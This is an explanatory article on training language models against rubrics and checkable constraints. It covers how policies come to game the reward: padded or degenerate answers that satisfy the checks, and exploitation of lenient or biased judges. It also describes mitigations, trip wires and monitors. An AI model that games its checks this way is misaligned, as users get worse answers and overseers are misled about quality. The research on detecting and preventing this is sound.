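# What happens to qualities left off the list when AI is trained against explicit criteria

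## How a list of criteria becomes a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A second AI model, the judge, scores each answer against a written list of criteria, and the training software adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more common. Developers use the method mostly for work that has no single right answer, such as medical advice, essays and research reports.

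No list names everything people want from an answer. A list for a medical question might cover the diagnosis and the dose but leave out brevity, clarity and the accuracy of the answer's other claims. Training can leave these unlisted qualities unchanged, improve them by accident or damage them, and the outcome varies by type of task. Economists found the same problem much earlier in pay schemes that reward only the measurable part of a job.

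### The rubric, the judge and the formula

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one prompt (the question or instruction given to the model). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Applying the right dosing formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents each carry a weight of 5. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first carries 4, and showing the arithmetic carries 3. The list continues down to a small penalty for failing to mention the risk of overcorrection. People rarely write these lists by hand. For this paper, OpenAI models wrote them from reference answers for roughly 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, with seven or eight criteria per prompt.

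The judge decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer qualifies. The standard reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The term $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. With positive weights the result lies between 0 and 1, so scores from long and short rubrics are comparable. If $k=1$ and the criterion is that the final answer matches a known solution, the formula reduces to the ordinary reward for mathematics problems.

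Most variants differ only slightly from the weighted sum. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer credit for avoiding undesirable properties and divides by the sum of the absolute weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training models to write research reports, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a grade from 0 to 4 and takes the same weighted mean. A larger change is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, but the weighted sum is still the usual choice.

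### From a score to a changed model

Most experiments with rubrics use a procedure that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training, seen as a rule for producing answers. The base model is the same model before that training began. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, 16 of them in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. The wording involves some randomness, so the answers differ.
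2. The judge scores every answer against the rubric.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$.
4. The software adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become a little more probable and answers with a negative one a little less.

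Then it moves to other prompts and repeats, often for hundreds of rounds.

An answer's advantage depends entirely on how it scores relative to the other answers to the same prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If every answer in the group succeeds, or every one fails, all the advantages are zero and the reward provides no training signal, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out for mathematical proofs. The same holds for a single criterion in a rubric. If none of the 16 answers meets a criterion, it adds nothing to any of their scores and cannot separate them, so the policy learns from easier criteria that some of the answers meet.

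GRPO in its basic form also gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so a false sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more probable along with the good ones. Many versions add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for drifting far from a reference model, usually the starting one. This penalty gives unlisted qualities some protection, but it also holds back improvement on the listed ones.

### Why developers took up explicit lists

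The older way to train on open-ended tasks was to collect many human comparisons between answers, train a reward model to predict them, and use that model's single score as the reward. Such models tend to give high scores for superficial features like length and formatting, and nobody can tell from the score why an answer did well. Mathematics and programming did not have this problem, because software can check the result. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model showed how much reinforcement learning could achieve in those fields. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who thought R1 might have inspired almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year.

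Rubrics offered a way to extend the approach to everything else. Gunjal and colleagues published their method in July 2025. Compared with training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 mark, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench scores answers by rubric, so a model that has only become good at satisfying rubrics will do well on it. GPQA-Diamond does not use rubrics, so the smaller gain there suggests that training against a list can improve things the list does not mention.

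In the same month, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, turned 130,000 user instructions into checklists of yes-or-no questions. They scored pairs of answers by checklist and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, using direct preference optimization instead of GRPO. Of the methods they compared, only theirs improved a Qwen model on all five benchmarks. As with GRPO, the checklist determines which answers become more common.

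*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists interpretability and control among the main motives for training against explicit criteria. A developer can read the list, see which criterion an answer failed, argue about whether it belongs there, and change its weight. This kind of audit is much less help with qualities missing from the list.

### How a worse answer gets a higher score

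In an invented case, a user writes that the carbon monoxide alarm at home is sounding and asks what to do. The rubric has five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells everyone to leave the house and call the emergency services from outside | 5 | met | not met |
| Advises a professional check of the boiler before anyone uses it again | 3 | met | met |
| Lists the symptoms of poisoning | 3 | not met | met |
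| Names likely sources of the gas | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains how to test the alarm | 1 | not met | met |
| **Score** | 15 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

Answer A is forty words long. Answer B is six hundred words long and suggests opening a window and looking for the source. It also says that carbon monoxide has a distinct smell, so an alarm without a smell is probably a false one. In fact, the gas is odorless. Anyone in that house is better off with A. But in a GRPO group of these two answers, the average reward is 0.60, A's advantage is −1 and B's is +1, so training makes answers like B more common.

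Part of the problem is that the points are added together, so B fails the one criterion that matters but makes up the points on symptoms, sources and alarm maintenance. If the scoring rule gave zero to any answer that failed the first criterion, A would still score 0.53 and B would score zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this case about medical rubrics, based on the difficulty of meeting each criterion. When a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to stay hydrated earn the same points, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model can't reliably do, maximizing the expected score gives no incentive to attempt the decision. Larger weights on the important criteria narrow the gap but, as the table shows, may not close it.

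The list also has no criterion for false statements or length, so B loses no points for its dangerous remark about the smell or for its several hundred surplus words. Adding a sixth criterion with weight 5, "makes no false statement about safety", would give A 13/20 (0.65) and B 10/20 (0.50), reversing their order with no change to the scoring rule. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward as measuring recall without precision. The reward measures how much of the desired content an answer includes, but not how much of the answer is correct and necessary. In RubricHub, a large public collection of rubrics, 90.2% of the criteria are presence-based, meaning that an answer meets them by including something. Only 8.6% are absence-based, meaning that an answer meets them by avoiding something. Under such a list, adding a paragraph can hardly ever lower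 the score.

Filling the gaps is hard because whoever writes the rubric has to foresee how the model will go wrong. About 13% of the medical criteria of Gunjal and colleagues were "pitfalls", meaning criteria that anticipate such errors, but in a separate test on HealthBench, dropping them left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that a language model writing pitfalls cannot anticipate the errors that actually occur. Viswanathan and colleagues found in early runs that their model sometimes produced a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. They then added to every checklist, at the maximum weight, a requirement to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a fitting tone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs the model that writes the rubrics to avoid criteria that a policy could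 satisfy through sheer length or keyword stuffing. It is disputed how much of the damage comes from missing criteria and how much from adding the criteria up.

The judge can also be wrong. Suppose B contained the line "in serious cases people have to leave their homes". A lax judge might count that as telling everyone to leave, which would raise B's score to 15/15. Mahmoud and colleagues gathered 53,447 cases in which the judge used in training had newly credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer did not state, as with the line about leaving home, and in 29.4% it accepted material that was only close to the right topic. Some judges are much more accurate than others. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the stronger panel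 82.9% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92.1% of the time. On science criteria, the figures were 75.8% and 92.1%. But even a perfect judge would give the original answer B 0.67, because that is the correct score under the rubric.

### Reward hacking, and telling damage from neglect

In all these cases the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Before a model has trained on any rubric, the score may track the quality of its answers quite well. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes that have nothing to do with quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy goes up and the intended quality goes down. The four steps of GRPO are enough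 to produce this, even if the model has no intent to cheat.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) documents a clear case in which the reward kept rising during training while performance on programming-contest problems fell. The reward came from a model that rated helpfulness, not from a rubric.

Finding that a quality declined during training is a stronger result than finding that it is low afterward. Suppose a trained model writes six-hundred-word answers to simple questions. Training has made concision worse if the base model wrote a hundred and fifty words, but has only failed to improve it if the base model's answers were already that long, as expected for a quality the reward ignores. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the two models on the same prompts, using a measure outside the reward. One such measure is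 rubric-free judging, in which a judge compares two answers for overall quality without seeing the criteria. On medical questions, judges working this way have preferred the base model's answers to those of the rubric-trained model.

Even a clear decline doesn't establish its cause, because a long training run can change a model in many ways. Identifying the cause requires a second run that differs only in the reward, and DeepSeek's supplement also includes such a comparison. DeepSeek's reasoning models often mixed languages within an answer. The team trained a small model of this kind twice, once with a reward for keeping to one language and once without. Language consistency gradually worsened without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were about the same in both runs, but coding results were slightly lower with the language reward. Keeping to one language therefore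 seems to have slightly reduced coding performance, and without the language reward, training gave the model no incentive to make that tradeoff.

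## Training models to obey checkable instructions

The simplest explicit criteria are those an ordinary computer program can check. For example, a user might ask for a summary and add that it must stay under 100 words, contain exactly five numbers, or use no commas. Researchers call the task the request and the added conditions constraints. The program counts the words or searches for commas and returns 1 or 0, so the lenient verdicts that complicate rubric training rarely arise. This makes checkable instructions a fairly clean test of what happens to unlisted qualities. The main unlisted quality here is whether the response answers the request.

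The standard test of this ability is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues built at Google and described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Human graders are slow and expensive, model judges can be wrong, and an instruction like "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard, so they used only instructions that a short program can verify. They chose 25 types and wrote 541 prompts, each containing one or more of them. But if a model must end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, a plain text comparison fails it. IFEval therefore also reports a loose score, for which the program removes bold markers and opening or closing pleasantries before checking.

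By 2025 even small models were scoring above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had overfitted their models to IFEval's 25 constraint types, so they built IFBench from 58 new ones. Its 300 prompts combine real user requests with constraints such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The team also showed how to train for the skill with IF-RLVR (instruction following by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), which uses the constraint checks as the reward in GRPO.

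### What the checking program leaves out

The programs that score responses on IFEval and IFBench don't take the request into account. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When they gave the model a request on its own, it wrote a substantive explanation, which three AI judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they added that the response must include exactly five numbers, the model's entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This earned full credit on IFBench because it contains five numbers, but the judges gave it 2.00.

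They then ran the same comparison on a group of frontier models, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to write lower-rated answers. Every model tested both with and without the constraints did well on the requests alone, so weak general ability does not explain the pattern. Ratings fell once the constraints were added, and fell furthest for the models best at satisfying constraints.

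A weakness of this comparison is that some constraints make a good answer harder to write. One IFBench-style instruction requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and the best possible summary under that rule will be worse than the best unrestricted one. The judges also rated each response against the request without its constraints, so they may have marked it down for oddities the user had demanded. A model that obeys more constraints would then get lower ratings even if it gave the same priority to answering the request.

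Scoring by constraints alone is still common. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation firm, bases its instruction-following score entirely on IFBench's constraint checks. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) uses 36 deterministic checks and passes a response only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. One of its prompts is for a short essay on renewable energy in three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word over eight letters, and including the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A response of six nonsense sentences would pass if it met these constraints.

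### Training on the constraints alone

Pyatkin and colleagues saw the damage when they applied IF-RLVR to a preference-trained version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on tests with fixed right answers fell much less, from 84.3 to 83.2 in school mathematics and from 68.7 to 66.4 in general knowledge, so a developer who checked only such tests would have missed most of the decline.

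One of the paper's sample outputs is an extreme case. The model was given a word problem about the price at which a flower shop would make the most profit, with instructions to write at least 972 words, include several keywords and highlight at least six passages. It repeated the keywords in bold and never attempted the problem.

Publicly released models follow the same pattern. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the OLMo 3 family, each pair with one checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and one from after. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. But OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so these comparisons can't show which part of the training was responsible.

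They also ran their own training on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written-out reasoning, and on Tülu 3 8B. Each of the 95,373 training prompts had one to five constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints met. Averaged over the five runs, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Response quality fell in every run, and its average dropped from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

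They also sorted the responses by whether the model had passed the check before and after training. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points when the model had failed before and passed afterward, and by 1.26 points when it had passed both times. In the second group, the old answer already met the constraint, so the difficulty of complying cannot explain the drop.

One prompt in that group asked the model to explain a piece of Python code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the smallest Qwen model explained the code in three sentences, met the constraint and got a 7. After training, it answered "config", which also met the constraint, and got a 1. Another prompt asked it to define four musical terms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four but ignored the marker. After training, it printed the marker and the four terms without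 defining any.

Many constraints are easier to satisfy with a short answer, because each extra word could break one. The smallest model's average response shrank from 485 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 152. Constraints on individual words were the hardest for the models, and across the five runs they brought the largest gains in compliance and the largest losses in quality.

The damage also showed up on other tests. ComplexBench, which uses rubrics to score responses to complex instructions, rates format separately from utility (usefulness and factual accuracy). IF-RLVR raised Tülu's format score from 51.43 to 55.35 but lowered its utility score from 58.89 to 49.99. Across three benchmarks of this kind, the trained models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

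### What the reward omits

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify the missing part. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the answer. A good policy should favor answers that are probable given both the request and the constraints:

$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\times p(c\mid y,x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The full rule also divides by $p(c\mid x)$, but that number is the same for every answer and has no effect on which one is best. Taking logarithms, the best answer maximizes

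$$\log p(c\mid y,x)+\log p(y\mid x).$$

The checking program is a good substitute for $p(c\mid y,x)$, the probability that the answer meets the constraints. But nothing in the IF-RLVR reward corresponds to $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the answer given the request alone.

A proper explanation that happens to contain five numbers would meet the constraint in the DeepSeek prompt, and so would the bare string "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Since $p(c\mid y,x)$ is 1 for each answer, Bayes' rule ranks them by $p(y\mid x)$ alone. That strongly favors the explanation, because a competent model that had seen only the request would be far more likely to write it. The checking program, however, gives both answers the same reward, so they get the same advantage in GRPO. If the bare string is the easier way to get five numbers right, training will push the policy toward it.

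The usual KL penalty does not solve this problem. It compares the model being trained with the starting model when both are given the request and the constraints together. With the smallest Qwen model, setting the penalty's coefficient to fifty times the default restored quality to its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was then 23.00%, barely above the untrained model's 22.22%.

The diagnosis assumes that the starting model answers plain requests well, because $p(y\mid x)$ is a reasonable guide to quality only if it does. Even then, $p(y\mid x)$ measures how typical an answer is, so an excellent answer can have a low probability because it is original.

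Still, the quantity is useful as a warning sign. Yoon and colleagues compute it as an average over the tokens of the answer,

$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $|y|$ the number of tokens. For the smallest Qwen model, training on constraints moved this average from −1.50 to −5.91. In terms of probability, the starting model would have given a typical token of the old answers about a 22% chance, and a typical token of the new ones about 0.3%. The average also fell in the OLMo 3 pairs. Computing it takes one pass of the starting model over the finished answer, with no judge and no human rater.

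A good answer can also have a low value. For example, IFBench includes an instruction to write every $N$th word in French, and even a perfect answer would look improbable given the request alone. It would be fairer to compare an answer's likelihood with that of the starting model's own answer to the same constrained prompt. The evidence also consists of averages over whole test sets, so it is unclear how reliably a low value identifies an individual bad answer.

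### Adding likelihood to the reward

Yoon and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the missing term to the reward. They gave the smallest Qwen model a bonus proportional to $e^{\ell}$ for any answer that met at least one constraint. Likelihood rose well above its starting level, but quality fell to 1.91, lower than without the bonus. The answers became long and repetitive, with average length more than tripling to 1,677 tokens and the share of distinct two-token sequences falling from 71% to 18%. Repetition increases the bonus because $\ell$ is an average over tokens. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model gives a near-certain probability to repeating it, so each further repetition adds tokens with a log-probability close to zero and raises the average.

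Their solution, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest possible one. Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one answer to the request alone. The likelihoods of these two answers, both computed given the request alone, are $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. They set the boundaries of three zones:

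| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below $\ell_0$ | share of constraints met | the answer may address the request less well than before training |
| Between $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ | share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it is above zero | the answer is at least as natural a reply as the old constrained one |
| Above $\ell_1$ | 0 | the answer is more predictable than an unconstrained reply, which suggests repetition |

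If $\ell_0$ is higher than $\ell_1$, there is no bonus zone, and the reward drops to zero above $\ell_1$. The comparison with what the starting model would have written resembles penalties that discourage an agent from changing its surroundings.

Suppose that $\ell_0$ is −1.6, $\ell_1$ is −0.9 and there is one constraint. A one-word answer that meets it, with a likelihood of −6, earns 1.0. A full answer that meets it at −1.2 earns 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.5 earns nothing. The small bonus can matter because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If every answer in a group meets the constraint, the 0.1 is the only difference left, and the division scales it up to full strength. This may be why quality held up in the trials even with a bonus of 0.001.

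The results for the smallest Qwen model show what each boundary does:

| Reward used in training | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average log-likelihood | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
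| CALIF without the lower boundary | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper boundary | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Removing the lower boundary lets terse answers earn the bonus too, and the result is about the same as training on constraints alone. Answers grow longer and more predictable without the upper boundary, and their quality slips. The exact position of the boundaries matters less, since results barely changed when the team estimated them from eight sampled answers instead of one and made the zone somewhat narrower or wider.

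Across all five models, CALIF brought constraint satisfaction to 34.64%, and quality was 4.59, compared with 4.51 before training. These runs used the same prompts and training settings as the IF-RLVR runs and changed only the reward, which is good evidence that the constraint-only reward caused the decline in quality. On the three rubric-based benchmarks, the CALIF models beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons.

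CALIF raised compliance by fewer than 8 percentage points, compared with about 18 for constraint-only training. Not all of that difference is a real loss, because the higher figure counts answers like "config" as successes. But someone who needs every output to fit a fixed format, for instance because another program will read it, may well prefer the model that complies more often. Another limitation is that CALIF mostly preserves quality and offers no way to make answers much better than the starting model's.

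### Rewarding the answer as well as the constraints

A more direct approach is to have another model assess the answer during training. Pyatkin and colleagues combined the constraint reward $V$ with a score $S$ from a reward model trained on human preferences. An answer that met some constraints received $V+1$ if $S$ was above 7, roughly the average score, and $V-0.5$ otherwise. The resulting model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the original 33.5, but its IFBench score was 30, against 44.6 without the preference reward. Combining the rewards therefore recovered most of the lost quality but erased about three quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints.

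Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a similar scheme, in which a judge's rating decided whether an answer got the bonus. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Tülu 3 scored 5.43 for quality and met 26.89% of constraints, compared with 5.23 and 29.78% for CALIF. The judge-based scheme scored higher on quality partly because its judge used the same prompt in training as the later quality test.

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a yes-or-no test of intent. The paper's standard example is an instruction to write a blog post title in double angle brackets, which a model can satisfy by returning "<<title>>". A judge model works out what the user wants and decides whether the response provides it. The reward is 1 if the response passes this test and every constraint check, and 0 otherwise. Viswanathan and colleagues included a similar requirement in their checklists, but as one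 weighted item, so a response that failed it could make up the score on other items.

To measure cheating, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions that invite such shortcuts, along with programs that detect the results: a copied placeholder, a dummy list, or a letter repeated to reach a word count. They call these trip wires and keep them out of the reward so that training doesn't teach the model to avoid them. The intent check reduced the share of trap instructions on which the model took a shortcut from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run with only scripted constraint checks, the share peaked at 65.74%. Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem.

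A model trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, compared with 87.43% for the best model trained with it. Anyone choosing by IFEval score would have picked a model that cheats more. Trip wires catch only the shortcuts that their designers thought of.

### Training runs without a clear decline

Training on explicit constraints does not always damage other qualities. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained models on 22,000 instructions averaging 6.2 constraints each. Most of the constraints concerned style or content, which a program cannot check, so a reasoning model judged those while code checked length, format and keywords. One model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and another's fell from 16.6 to 15.5. There may have been no large fall because the constraints covered more of what makes an answer good. The starting model may matter too. The one that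 improved was a version of Tülu 3 from before preference training, so it had much less open-ended quality to lose than the version Pyatkin and colleagues used.

Amazon also got good results with a much larger model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training process for a model with 106 billion parameters. The instruction-following stage raised the model's IFBench score from 63.8 to 77.8. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 67.9 to 71.1, while its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition fell from 87.6 to 86.4. The team saw no serious reward hacking at this stage. About half of the training data consisted of long conversations with criteria checked by a judge, such as whether a suggested recipe is safe given an allergy the user mentioned earlier.

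GPQA and AIME have fixed right answers, however, and scores on such tests barely changed in the run where Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12 points. The Amazon team gives no score for open-ended answers until three stages later, but it does report that final answers became shorter during training when the criteria covered only what a response had to satisfy. When the team added criteria for desirable but optional content, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the model wrote long, redundant answers that tried to cover everything.

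*SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the clearest counterexample, because training a model to obey more constraints did not make its answers less accurate. The paper pairs university-level science problems with constraints drawn from good scientific practice, such as giving units, stating assumptions and checking that a solution fits the boundary conditions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 910 problems, first by imitation of reference solutions and then by reinforcement learning. The share of single-constraint problems on which the model complied rose from 5.0% to 11.7%, and answer correctness went from 24.3% to 25.7%.

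But correctness was one of the training criteria. It made up 30% of the reward, and compliance with the constraints made up the other 70%. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens to unlisted qualities, though it suggests that rewarding correctness may protect it. The change is also small, about five of the 334 test problems. And the training put little pressure on the model, which still met every constraint on only 7.0% of problems.

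The correctness figures are also hard to reconcile. The main results give 30.2% after imitation and 31.7% after both imitation and reinforcement learning, but an appendix gives 25.7%. Correctness rose slightly during reinforcement learning if the main results are right, but fell by more than four points if the appendix figure describes the same final model.

### Reliance on model judges

Yoon and colleagues measured quality only with model judges, and their main training results use only one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its instructions include depth and creativity among the criteria, so it may give low scores to short answers that would satisfy a busy user. Some of the measured fall in quality could reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers. That bias can't explain the 1 it gave to "config", but it makes the average of 2.96 harder to interpret.

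Judges also differ in how strict they are. Su and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash check compliance with scientific constraints, and their pass rates were 68.7% and 88.0%. After the team specified what counts as sufficient evidence, the rates were 79.1% and 81.4%. Comparing one model before and after training is safer than comparing absolute scores across papers, because the same judge applies the same standard both times. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark that tests format and meaning together over several turns of conversation, includes an analysis of how the choice of judge changes a model's score.

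Human graders also make mistakes. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) measures how well people and models can tell whether a response follows its constraints. It uses the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect grader. People scored 0.923 at recognizing constraints that a response had followed but 0.744 at recognizing violations, which are the errors a training reward most needs to catch.

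Peng and colleagues compared code with a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, as judges of paired responses in which one broke a constraint. Code picked the better response more often when the violation concerned length, format or keywords (60.6% of the time, against 31.5% for the model), while the model did better on style and content (48.1%, against 13.2% for code). In training, reward rose faster when it came from the model judge alone than from code alone, possibly because a model judge is easier to fool.

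Some of the evidence for a decline doesn't depend on a judge. The 65.74% peak came from the trip wires, which are simple programs that look for copied placeholders and similar tricks. The smallest Qwen model's answers also shrank by more than two thirds, measured in tokens.

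## Medical answers trained against rubrics

A program can count words or look for commas with almost no errors, but grading medical advice requires an AI judge. The model being trained can then gain points without helping the patient, either by satisfying the list at the expense of everything else or by writing things that the judge wrongly marks as satisfying it. Both look the same on a training curve. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, have made the fullest attempt to tell them apart.

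### Separating the judge from the list

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts in some runs and 19,806 science prompts in others. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, which the model was never shown during training.

Each field had two training runs, identical except for the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers often use a weak one.

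Three frontier models that took no part in the training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as an evaluation panel. The panel applied the rubrics to the same answers the training judge had scored, so any difference in score had to come from the judges. It also compared the trained model's answers with the base model's without seeing the rubric. If the panel prefers the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it, careless judging can't be the main explanation, because the same three models made both judgments.

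The team compared the panel's grades with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and on fails and is 100 for a perfect match. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80 in both. It was about as good as the panel on this test, so an even better judge would probably not have changed much.

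### Credit for criteria that were not met

To follow judge errors through training, the team saved the model every 25 steps and looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge accepted at this checkpoint but had rejected at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c\in N_t} w_c}$$

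Here $N_t$ is the set of new credits at checkpoint $t$, $R_t$ is the subset that every panel member rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects only the first, the rate is 50%. A criterion stays out of the numerator if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Across all runs, the weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one. Both judges made nearly the same mix of mistakes, which barely changed during training. With the weak medical judge, the rate for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 also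 started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had for the small model.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria on the base model's answers. Testing the judge at that stage is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it will grade later answers, when the policy has been trained for hundreds of steps to produce what the judge accepts.

The 65% rate leaves out everything the judge credited earlier, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the final score was false. The rate could also rise somewhat just because real progress slows. More of the new credits will then be chance reversals, where a slightly different wording changes a careless judge's answer from no to yes.

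HealthBench provides an outside check. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. On a fixed sample of 1,000 conversations, the base model scored 21.4 out of 100. The model trained with the weak judge reached 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, even though the weak judge's scores kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. The two runs differed only in the judge, so the judge probably caused the gap.

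Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to know which ones a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by introducing one bias at a time. In their setup, CHERRL, an ordinary judge scores each answer against its rubric, and a second judge adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a particular irrelevant feature. The feature was certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise, or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on health conversations and on general instructions, for eight runs in all.

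In six of the eight cases, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It exploited the bonuses for blessings and favored words early and the one for self-praise late. Features that already tended to appear in good answers at the start of training spread fastest, presumably because the reward for good answers also reinforced them. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

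Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads the training logs, without access to the separate scores, and estimates when the exploitation began. It compares early answers with late ones, and its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that inspected each step on its own raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

These findings all concern the judge. CHERRL treats the ordinary judge's rubric score as the true quality of an answer, so this measure misses any quality the rubric leaves out. One result may reflect such a loss: even without a planted bias, training on health rubrics lowered the model's score on WritingBench, a test of general writing, from 4.5 to 4.1.

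### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

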